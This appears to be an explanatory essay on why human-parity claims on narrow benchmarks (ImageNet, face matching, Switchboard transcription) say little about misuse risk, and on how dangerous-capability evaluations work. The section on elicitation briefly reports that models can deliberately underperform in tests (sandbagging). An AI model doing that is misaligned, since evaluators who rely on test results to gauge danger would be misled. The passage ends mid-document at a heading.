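# Human Parity Claims on Narrow Benchmarks and the Assessment of Dangerous AI Capabilities

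## What a parity claim says and what a danger assessment needs to know

A human parity claim is a statement that an AI system performs at least as well as people on a stated test. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. The human baseline is the score that a particular group of people reached on the same tasks, under stated time limits and with stated tools. Developers have made parity claims for recognising images (on the ImageNet benchmark, in 2015), transcribing speech, translating news and, more recently, answering expert questions in virology.

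Another line of testing deals with misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system could seriously help someone trying to cause harm, or cause harm itself. The same set of questions can be used for both a parity claim and a dangerous-capability evaluation, which makes it easy to confuse the two purposes. A parity claim compares the system's score with the scores of particular people on a particular test, while an assessment of misuse has to determine whether an attacker could do more harm with the system than without it. That depends on the attacker's skills and supplies, and on all the obstacles to carrying out the harm. A system can beat specialists on a written test and be of little use to a would-be poisoner, and a fraudster can rob many people with a system that is plainly worse than a human con artist.

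### The parts of a parity claim

Every parity claim depends on a sample of tasks, a scoring rule, the people chosen for comparison, the time and tools those people had, and a statistical criterion for "as good as". Changing any one of these can reverse the verdict even though the system stays the same. In an invented example, a system correctly answers 62% of 200 questions about laboratory problems, a panel of specialists averages 58%, and the developer announces that the system outperforms specialists.

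| Part of the claim | As announced | Changed to | Verdict after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sample | 100 recall questions and 100 about photographs of failed experiments | The photograph questions alone | System 44%, specialists 56% |
| Scoring rule | A mark for each right answer | A mark off for each wrong one | System 24%, specialists 46%, because they left 30% blank and the system guessed |
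| People | The panel's average | The panel's best member | System 62%, best specialist 71% |
| Time and tools | 15 minutes a question, no internet | An hour and a search engine | System 62%, specialists 70% |
| Statistical criterion | The higher score wins | The lead must be too large for chance to explain | No winner: chance alone could move the system's score by about 7 points either way |

Real announcements involve all of these choices. Multiple-choice scores deserve particular suspicion because models can reach the right option through shortcuts, which inflates the scores, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts. For the human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what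 qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Without those facts, a reader cannot tell whether the system beat experts performing at their best or tired volunteers who had no reference materials.

The statistical criterion is the least visible part of a parity claim and perhaps the easiest to abuse, because a less precise test is more likely to show "no significant difference from humans". Suppose a system scores 50% and the specialists score 58%. On 50 questions the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the gap is not significant and a developer could call it parity. On 2,000 questions the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and the system is clearly worse than the specialists. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing for safety studies, which have the same problem. The researcher decides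 in advance how large an effect would matter, then has to show that the true effect is smaller than that.

Even a careful parity claim is about performance on a test. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions, particularly in field conditions, meaning the real inputs, users, obstacles and consequences involved when people use a system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, suggests that developers show external validity by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The difference can matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice,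 yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

Making the test more realistic does not always solve the problem either. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a hacking task in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in some code. If the flaw appeared in the training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory. If the model has internet access, it can look the flaw up, and the task then measures how well it uses known flaws rather than how well it discovers new ones. Removing internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online.

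### How dangerous-capability evaluations work

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these evaluations as measurements against a threshold. The evaluator picks a level of capability that would enable severe harm, then tests the system on tasks that stand in for the harmful activity to judge whether it is approaching that level. These proxy tasks range from questions about hazardous knowledge, through tasks that a model attempts on its own with software tools, to trials in which people try something difficult with the model's help.

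*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two assessment designs that are common among developers. One compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer judged safe enough to release. The other tests for a single skill that experts believe attackers are held back by lacking, such as competence in a wet lab, where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical materials. The Frontier Model Forum lists the typical harms of concern as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

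Developers run many of these tests themselves before release. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and describes how such policies commit a company to test its models against capability thresholds. Governments also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, assesses them for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. NIST's list of recent work includes an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute.

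### Why a low score proves more than a high one

Many of these evaluations are rule-out tests, which use a low score to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose that growing a certain virus requires diagnosing failed experiments, and that answering written questions about failed experiments is easier than diagnosing them at the bench. A model that fails the written questions then cannot supply the diagnosis at the bench, and a novice who depends on it for that step cannot get past it. NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives similar advice. Developers can start with cheap tests, and weak results on one step of a harmful task, or on something simpler than the task, count as evidence that the danger is absent. If the cheap tests are inconclusive or point to a risk, developers move on to more expensive and precise ones.

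The score has to be far below the experts', though, because a small gap cannot make up for underestimates in testing or later gains in capability. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. An evaluator who spends an afternoon on this may see much less than an attacker who spends a month. NIST advises evaluators to allow for this difference when they interpret results. The EU code goes further and requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Possible measures include extra computing time, better tools and further training of the model. Models can also underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report this from experiments. Because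 capabilities grow between rounds of testing, developers set a safety buffer below the threshold, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

A score above the experts removes the grounds for ruling the danger out and makes danger somewhat more likely, but does not prove it. The model may still fail in the laboratory or at the other steps, or add nothing to what the attacker could have found with a search engine. NIST warns that inexpensive benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic tests then fail to confirm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude went within a year from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a virology troubleshooting test, at a time when it still could not do science autonomously at an expert level.

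Developers ran into this asymmetry in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stricter protections because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", according to a statement quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. ASL-3 is Anthropic's label for the level at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards that year for similar reasons. The companies could not rule out the risks, but this does not show that the models were dangerous or that the concerns were false alarms.

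Part of the trouble was saturation, which occurs when leading systems score so high on a benchmark that it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI found that models have moved from mostly below the expert baselines in early 2023 to well above them on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once a test used to rule out a dangerous capability saturates, the judgement has to rest on other evidence, which can be weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Because most of the relevant tests had saturated, Anthropic based that conclusion primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

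### What the attacker already has

How much a capability matters depends on what the attacker lacks. A threat pathway is the sequence of steps a given kind of attacker must complete to cause a given harm, and a model typically helps with only some of them. Gekker and colleagues consider software developers who work at a power plant or similar site and might attack it from within. These developers can already program and already know the plant, so testing a model's skill at programming, or at researching the target from outside, would reveal little about the risk. Gekker and colleagues focus instead on the ability to move from one machine to others across the internal network while still running malicious code. They suggest setting the danger threshold at the point where standard security software would probably miss this movement.

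*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote in August 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pictures this as "distance to harm". A gate marks the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. A ladder represents the actor's resources: expertise, money, materials, facilities, access and staff. Almost every actor starts with some of the ladder built. A state has most of it, a trained biologist has part of it, and a novice has very little. AI adds rungs by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting failures, and a danger assessment has to estimate the gap that remains.

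A recent experiment described in the CSIS piece shows why it matters what an actor can already do. Researchers used AI models to design thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and found 16 that worked. This gives a well-equipped laboratory a new capability but changes little for a novice, because the work also took expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening. Similarly, learning how uranium enrichment works changes little for a group that has no centrifuges.

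The picture has limits. It suggests a single route upwards, when attackers can often go around a missing step, and it treats feasibility as a line that one is either above or below. Measuring uplift fills in some of what it leaves out. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can achieve with an AI system over what they achieve with other available tools, such as a web search. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio:

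U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

The people without AI keep their search engines and manuals, since taking those away would exaggerate how much the AI helps. A further condition, in which the AI works alone, shows whether the person is contributing anything or merely passing on the model's output. The success rate with AI is divided by the rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means the AI gave no help. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, and the paper flags that result for the closest scrutiny. Ratios need to be read alongside the raw numbers, because an attacker's chance of success could rise from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 18% to 90%, and the ratio would be 5 in both cases. Still, this is the right comparison for assessing danger, because an uplift study compares people who have AI with people who don't, whereas a parity claim compares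 an AI system with people.

### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose a harm requires six independent steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If an AI system raises the chance for one step to 95%, better than most experts manage, the overall chance becomes 0.95 × 0.6⁵, or about 7%. A parity claim about that step would be true, but the attacker would still fail about 93% of the time. If the system raised all six steps to 95%, the overall chance would be about 74%. The uplift ratio is about 1.6 in the first case and nearly 16 in the second, but a benchmark that covers only the one step would give the same score in both.

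The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent, and if they are not, the true chance could be higher or lower. If one underlying skill decides every step, an attacker who gets through the first will probably get through the rest, and the starting chance could be as high as 60%. Two independent tries at each step raise the chance per step from 60% to 84% and the overall chance from 5% to about 35%, so a model that only helps people notice a failure and try again could matter more than one that excels at a single step. But if one step needs a material the attacker cannot get, the overall chance is zero, however good the model is at the other five.

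Fraud is different because the attacker does not need any particular attempt to succeed. Suppose an automated scam works on 2% of the people it reaches, while a human con artist succeeds 5% of the time but can only make 100 calls. In 1,000 independent attempts, the automated scam will claim about 20 victims, compared with about 5 for the human. The system is less persuasive than the human but claims four times as many victims. A rule-out test with human-level persuasion as its threshold would have cleared it, even though the fraud does not require that level of skill. Criminals already use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, although Bengio and colleagues caution that systematic data on the frequency and severity of such use remain limited. For fraud, the important measurements are the cost of an attempt and how many attempts get past spam filters and banks.

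## Image recognition: ImageNet in 2015 and face matching

In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their system had beaten people on ImageNet, the benchmark that most computer vision researchers then used to measure progress. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no published system had done this before. The system got 4.94% of the test photographs wrong, compared with a human figure of 5.1%. The claim was true as worded, but the human figure came from one person.

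### The task and the human baseline

The ImageNet contest uses photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Each photograph has one official label from a list of 1,000 classes, which includes objects such as letter openers and spotlights and more than a hundred breeds of dog. A system gives five labels per photograph and is counted as correct if any of them matches the official one. The extra guesses help because a photograph may show a desk, a laptop, a mouse and a coffee mug, but only one of these is the official answer.

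Developers train their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers score the systems on 100,000 others with secret labels. Kaiming He and colleagues reached an error rate of 4.94% by combining the answers of six neural networks. Their best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on a separate set of 50,000 photographs, so it would probably have done worse than the human figure.

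That figure came from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' paper on the contest. The organisers built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which classes were on the list, so the organisers relied on two people who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the paper, writes on his website that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet" and that the job required him to learn a lot about dog breeds.

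Whether the machine wins depends on which person it is compared with. On the photographs labelled by the less practised annotator, GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, had an error rate of 5.8%, against the annotator's 12.0%. By that baseline, a machine was making about half as many mistakes as a person some six months before Microsoft's announcement. The organisers also calculated an "optimistic" human score from 204 photographs that both annotators had labelled. If a photograph counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the human error rate falls to 2.4%, about half of what Microsoft's system later achieved on the full test. That figure is shaky because it rests on only five errors and in effect gives the human side ten guesses instead of five. Still, plausible human error rates range from 2.4% to 12.0%, a far wider spread than the 0.16 points by which Microsoft's system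 won.

On a test of 1,500 photographs, 0.16 points is two or three photographs. Chance alone could have moved the annotator's score by about 1.1 points either way, and the system had answered the full set of 100,000 while the annotator saw only a sample. By the usual statistical standards this was a tie with one well-practised person. (The speech recognition claim of 2016 rested on a similarly thin human baseline.)

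Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors that GoogLeNet and the better annotator made on the 1,500 photographs, which are more informative than the totals. About 37% of the human errors were confusions between similar breeds or species, compared with 7% of the machine's. Another 24% happened because the annotator did not realise that the right class was on the list. Small or thin objects accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors, and colour-filtered photographs for 13%. GoogLeNet also misclassified drawings, statues and plush toys. None of the annotator's errors occurred because an object was small or thin, or because it was shown as a drawing or a toy. Many of GoogLeNet's errors therefore involved objects that a child would recognise, whereas the annotator's came largely from not knowing the breeds or the list.

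He and colleagues warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that on common objects "machines still have obvious errors in cases that are trivial for humans". Jian Sun, one of the four researchers, gave a similar warning in Microsoft's announcement, Eckel's *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*. Sun said that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow while computers still sometimes do, but that computers are better at telling one breed of sheep from another. Sun also said that the team needed more tests in real-world conditions.

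### New photographs and better-trained people

By 2019, developers had spent most of a decade tuning their systems on the same ImageNet photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how well the scores would carry over to new ones. They collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the labels under the original instructions. This was about as easy a test of external validity as one could design, because the source, classes and procedure were all the same.

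Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across the models Recht and colleagues tested. The best model dropped from 83% to 72% with one guess per photograph, and from 96% to 90% with five. They equate the five-guess drop to about five years of progress in the field.

The drop does not appear to come from developers fitting their models to the old test. If it did, the newest models should have gained least on the new photographs, because they came out of the most rounds of tuning. Instead, the ranking of the models barely changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Sampling error could not explain the drop either, since it amounts to about one point with 10,000 photographs. The researchers concluded that their photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover almost exactly the original scores by choosing only the easiest candidates.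 A small difference in how people had cleaned the data therefore lowered scores by more than ten points, many times the margin on which the parity claim depended.

Harder photographs might also lead people to make more mistakes. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, with five of the researchers as the human contestants. They first changed the scoring rule. Allowing one guess marks a system wrong for naming the desk when the official answer is the laptop, but allowing five can make a hard question trivial. For example, the list contains five kinds of turtle, so a system that recognises only "turtle" can name all five. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 photographs and marked every acceptable label. Each contestant then got one guess, which was correct if it matched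 any acceptable label.

All five people trained on 3,000 photographs and wrote a guide to 431 of the classes. They then spent 28 days labelling 2,000 photographs, half from the original ImageNet and half from the new set. They could consult 100 example pictures per class. The table gives the percentage correct for three of the five people and for the best model, trained on a billion Instagram photographs.

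| Contestant | Original photographs | New photographs | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Weakest labeller (A) | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Best labeller on the originals (E) | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Shankar and colleagues describe the newest models as on par with their best human labeller on the original photographs, although in their own paired test that labeller had a small lead that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. On the new photographs, the model's score fell six points, while all five people stayed within a point of their earlier scores.

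The dog classes account for much of the rest. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, even the weakest labeller was more accurate than the best model. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 wrong, mostly photographs of objects, such as a cup and a nail. People would have won more clearly on a benchmark with fewer dogs, and the models might well have won on one made up entirely of dogs.

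The human labellers had some advantages. They were researchers with a stake in the result, and they helped decide which labels were acceptable. Three of them had seen the test photographs before, though they stayed away from the data for six months. But the two who had never seen them also beat the best model, by less than 2 points on the original photographs and by 5 to 7 points on the new ones. Shankar and colleagues put their five labellers 3 to 9 points above the models of early 2015, so the Microsoft system would have scored below this human baseline.

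### Image models in 2026

Models have since improved enough that errors in ImageNet's labels have become a problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers most often report scores on. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, that a third of the photographs had more than one correct label, and that 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from the list of 1,000 classes. In 2014 the contest's organisers had found five wrong labels in their sample of 1,500. The two counts cover different photographs and use different standards, but a benchmark with errors on anything like this scale cannot settle which of two scores is better when they differ by a sixth of a percentage point.

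Scored against corrected labels, the best specialist model names an acceptable class with a single guess for 91.4% of the photographs, compared with 77.6% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's score by about five points and left the specialist's almost unchanged, perhaps because a system trained on ImageNet's labels also learns some of their mistakes.

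Volkov and colleagues conclude that language models that accept images now routinely match or beat untrained online workers at labelling them, and that a trained person working with a model does better than either. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an experiment on about 3,000 of the most disputed photographs. Trained annotators saw several candidate labels in random order, without knowing which came from the older model GPT-4o. About half the time they accepted the model's label, alone or alongside their own earlier one.

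Researchers often build harder benchmarks by keeping the pictures that models get wrong. This method also collects labelling errors, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled picture is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a harder successor to ImageNet, are mislabelled. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies on a single annotator for much of the set, but a low score on such a benchmark may partly reflect correct answers marked wrong.

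Other recent tests show people far ahead. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people averaged 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 53.6%. Most failures came from missing or misreading something visible, or from missing something the scene implied, and only 5% were errors of logic. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 simple visual questions. The best model answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three tries, and no model exceeded 27.5% on counting questions.

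Both gaps result partly from how the questions were chosen. Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 questions and kept only those on which every reviewer agreed, which discards the ones that people find confusing. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly, then removed the questions that were too easy for models. This is a sensible way to find models' weaknesses, but it can't show that people see better in general, just as ImageNet couldn't show that models do. In late 2026, image models are better than most people at naming species and breeds but worse at counting eggs in a tray or working out who is in charge in a room, so whether they have reached "human level" depends on which task is tested.

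### DeepFace and the celebrity photographs

Face recognition would be more useful to a criminal than telling terrier breeds apart, because it can identify strangers. A parity claim for it appeared at about the same time. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) described a Facebook system trained on four million photographs of more than 4,000 people. It scored 97.35% on the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark, a result they described as "closely approaching human-level performance".

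Labeled Faces in the Wild is a test of whether two photographs show the same person. It contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and the standard test uses 6,000 pairs, half of which show the same person. The human baseline dates from 2009, when researchers had ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each pair and averaged their answers. The workers scored 99.20% on the original photographs and 97.53% when the researchers blacked out everything except the face. DeepFace came within 0.2 percentage points of the workers' face-only score, but made more than three times as many errors as they made on the original photographs.

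When the researchers instead hid the face and left the rest of the picture visible, people still scored 94.27%. They could go by hair, clothes and background, and two photographs from the same press conference probably show the same person. This means that much of the matching on this benchmark could be done without seeing a face. Taigman and colleagues note that the subjects were celebrities, about 75% of them male, and that professional photographers took most of the pictures. Such pictures have little in common with stills from a shop's security camera.

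### From matching two photographs to searching millions

Unlocking a phone requires one comparison, between the face in front of the camera and the face of the owner. Identifying a stranger requires a comparison with everyone in a database, and errors that hardly matter in a single comparison add up. If a system wrongly accepts a share *f* of pairs that show different people, and the database holds *N* other people, then

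expected number of false matches = *f* × *N*

If DeepFace's 2.65% error rate applied equally to pairs of photos showing the same person and pairs showing different people, comparing one face with those of a million strangers would produce about 26,500 false matches. An operator can reduce false matches by setting a stricter threshold, but the system will then miss more true matches.

Even a perfect score on Labeled Faces in the Wild would leave this problem open. The benchmark has only 3,000 pairs that show different people, which is too few to measure the error rates that matter in a search. A system that gets all of them right probably has a false match rate below about one in a thousand, but that could still mean up to 1,000 false matches per million faces. The benchmark is also too easy, because two random celebrities usually look nothing alike, whereas a search picks out the people in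 the database who look most like the target.

*The MegaFace Benchmark* (2016) reports that several groups had already passed human performance on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with near-perfect scores. In its own test, algorithms must find the right person among "distractors", photographs of other people, whose number increases from ten to a million.

The most thorough tests of face search come from NIST. In 2018 it tested 127 algorithms on a database of 26.6 million photographs, mostly well-lit portraits. No human could have competed at a search of this size. The best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with about 4% in 2014, the year DeepFace was published.

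A second NIST study, published in December 2019, examined how the errors of 189 algorithms varied between groups of people. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and East Asian faces as for white ones, though some showed much smaller differences. In database searches, the false match rate was highest for Black women. An overall accuracy figure does not reveal these differences, particularly when it comes from a benchmark of mostly male celebrities.

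### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home for stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. The Michigan State Police had run a blurry still from the shop's security video through a face search, which returned his old driving licence photograph. Williams was innocent, but a security contractor who had watched the video and had not seen the theft in person then picked him out of a photo line-up. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent nearly a week in jail. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. All three are Black. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that it had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States.

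The parity claim would not have warned anyone of these errors, and if anything it suggested that the software was reliable. NIST's results were more useful because they showed that false matches were more common for some groups than others, and that poor photographs were harder to match than portraits. But the software's error was only one step in each case. The police treated a search result that should have served as a lead as something close to an identification. The photo line-up made matters worse, because a search for lookalikes will naturally produce someone who also looks like the suspect to a witness. Detroit acknowledged the problem in its 2024 settlement with Williams, which bars its police from arresting anyone solely on the basis of a face search.

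The arrests show that a system can be excellent on a benchmark and still help put innocent people in jail, but not how often this happens. Eight is a minimum, since police often do not disclose that they used face recognition, and nobody has published the reliable count of searches needed to calculate an error rate.

### When the match is correct

Misuse tends to involve software that works. In 2016 the Russian company NtechLab offered a public app, FindFace, that matched photographs of strangers to profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Within months, users of an online forum were using it to identify women who had appeared in pornography or advertised as sex workers, and sending the pictures to the women's families and friends. In 2019, Moscow police used face recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester,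 and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. A more accurate system would have made both kinds of abuse easier.

In 2014, Taigman and colleagues wrote that the social and cultural implications of face recognition were far-reaching, but that the gap between machines and people served as "a buffer from having to deal with these implications". On this view, the danger begins at human parity. Later events arguably supported this view, since systems outperformed people on Labeled Faces in the Wild around 2015 and FindFace appeared the following year.

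I don't think the timing supports much, though.

The algorithm behind FindFace had competed in the MegaFace challenge, where it ranked the right person first in about 73% of searches among a million distractors. This was far below the near-perfect scores on celebrity pairs, but it was good enough for the harassers, who could look through the top few results, check names and mutual friends, and try another photograph if the search failed. A wrong guess had no consequences for them, though it could seriously harm the woman they had misidentified.

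The comparison with people also leaves out the software's ability to search large numbers of photographs. A person who compared one face per second, without sleeping, would need more than 11 days to get through a million. Before face search, a stalker with a snapshot of a stranger had no practical way to search that many, so even a system noticeably worse than people at judging a single pair would have provided substantial uplift. The size of the database mattered at least as much as the accuracy. Labeled Faces in the Wild has 13,233 photographs, while Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to the police, had collected more than three billion from the web by early 2020, according to the New York Times.

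## Speech transcription: the Switchboard claim of 2016

In October 2016, Microsoft announced a system that "recognizes the words in a conversation as well as a person does". *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported the narrower result that the system made slightly fewer mistakes than a commercial transcription service on less than four hours of recorded telephone calls. As with ImageNet, the margin was tiny and the human baseline was open to dispute, but this time a rival company measured the baseline again and got a different result.

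### Counting wrong words

Researchers score a transcript by comparing it with a reference, a careful human transcript that they treat as correct. They count the fewest changes that would turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the reference:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

Here *S* is the number of substitutions (wrong words), *D* the number of deletions (missing words), *I* the number of insertions (extra words) and *N* the number of words in the reference. Suppose a caller says "I did not send the money to her on Friday" and the system transcribes it as "I did send the money to him on Friday night". The system has dropped "not", replaced "her" with "him" and added "night", which is three errors in ten words, a rate of 30%.

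Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the", even though it reverses the meaning of the sentence. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a system can add any number of words. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and in the worst case made more than 21 errors for every word spoken.

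Microsoft's test recordings came from an evaluation that NIST ran in 2000. In the Switchboard part, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in the CallHome part friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each part has 40 speakers and about 21,500 words. CallHome is harder because people who know each other speak more casually and assume more shared knowledge, and sometimes a second person joins the call on the same line.

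The system got 5.8% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. On Switchboard the difference comes to about 20 words. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two of the researchers, reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

The system and the human transcribers also made similar errors, mostly on short words such as "I", "it" and "and". At a speech technology conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had made. The visitors were right in 53% of 353 trials, about as often as if they had guessed. The main difference was that the system often confused "uh", which people say when they want to keep talking, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on.

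### Two measurements of human performance

Microsoft's researchers wanted to know how well professionals transcribe on an ordinary working day. The company already sent recordings to a commercial transcription service every week, and one week the researchers added the test calls to the batch without saying so. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the text. They heard the same short clips as the system, with only one side of the conversation. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, a later version of the paper by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, describes the human figure as an error rate for "commercial bulk transcription", which is more exact than "human parity".

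The 5.9% figure seemed high to IBM's researchers, since people in the field had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, though that number traced back only to a "personal communication". Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, therefore ran their own test with Appen, IBM's transcription supplier. Appen chose three transcribers for their past work and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. The three transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a fourth, senior transcriber then checked the results. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers could also hear the whole conversation, unlike Microsoft's.

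| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcription service | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best of IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Weakest of the three, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |

Saon and colleagues used the best transcriber's score as the human baseline. This somewhat overstates human accuracy, because they chose that transcriber by score on the test itself. On Switchboard, the choice of transcriber determines whether people beat Microsoft's system, since the weakest transcriber did worse than the system. On CallHome, the choice does not affect the result, because all three transcribers comfortably beat both companies' systems. Much of the gap between the two human figures on CallHome comes from missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times and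 IBM's best transcriber 20 times, which may reflect the pace of commercial work more than human hearing.

Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the recordings that developers use for training, so a system could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's system. Its error rate was higher on the four unfamiliar speakers (7.5%, against 5.9% for the others), but so was that of the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who had not trained on any of the speakers. The four were apparently harder to understand. This is a reasonable answer, though four speakers are too few to settle the matter.

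In August 2017, Microsoft matched the stricter human figure. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported a 5.1% error rate with a system that used the earlier part of a conversation to help predict the next words. Microsoft tested the system only on Switchboard, so the result did not show whether it had closed the larger gap on CallHome.

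A single number probably can't represent human performance here. On similar calls, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes many of these recordings, found that transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully and 9.6% when they worked quickly. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reports that 95% of the disagreements between the careful transcribers were "judgment calls" about contractions, stumbles and speech that was fast or hard to make out. Reductions in the error rate below about 4% may therefore mostly reflect agreement about how to transcribe ambiguous speech.

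Microsoft itself listed what remained unsolved in 2017: noisy places with distant microphones, accented speech, and speaking styles and languages with little training data.

### Accents, noise and invented text

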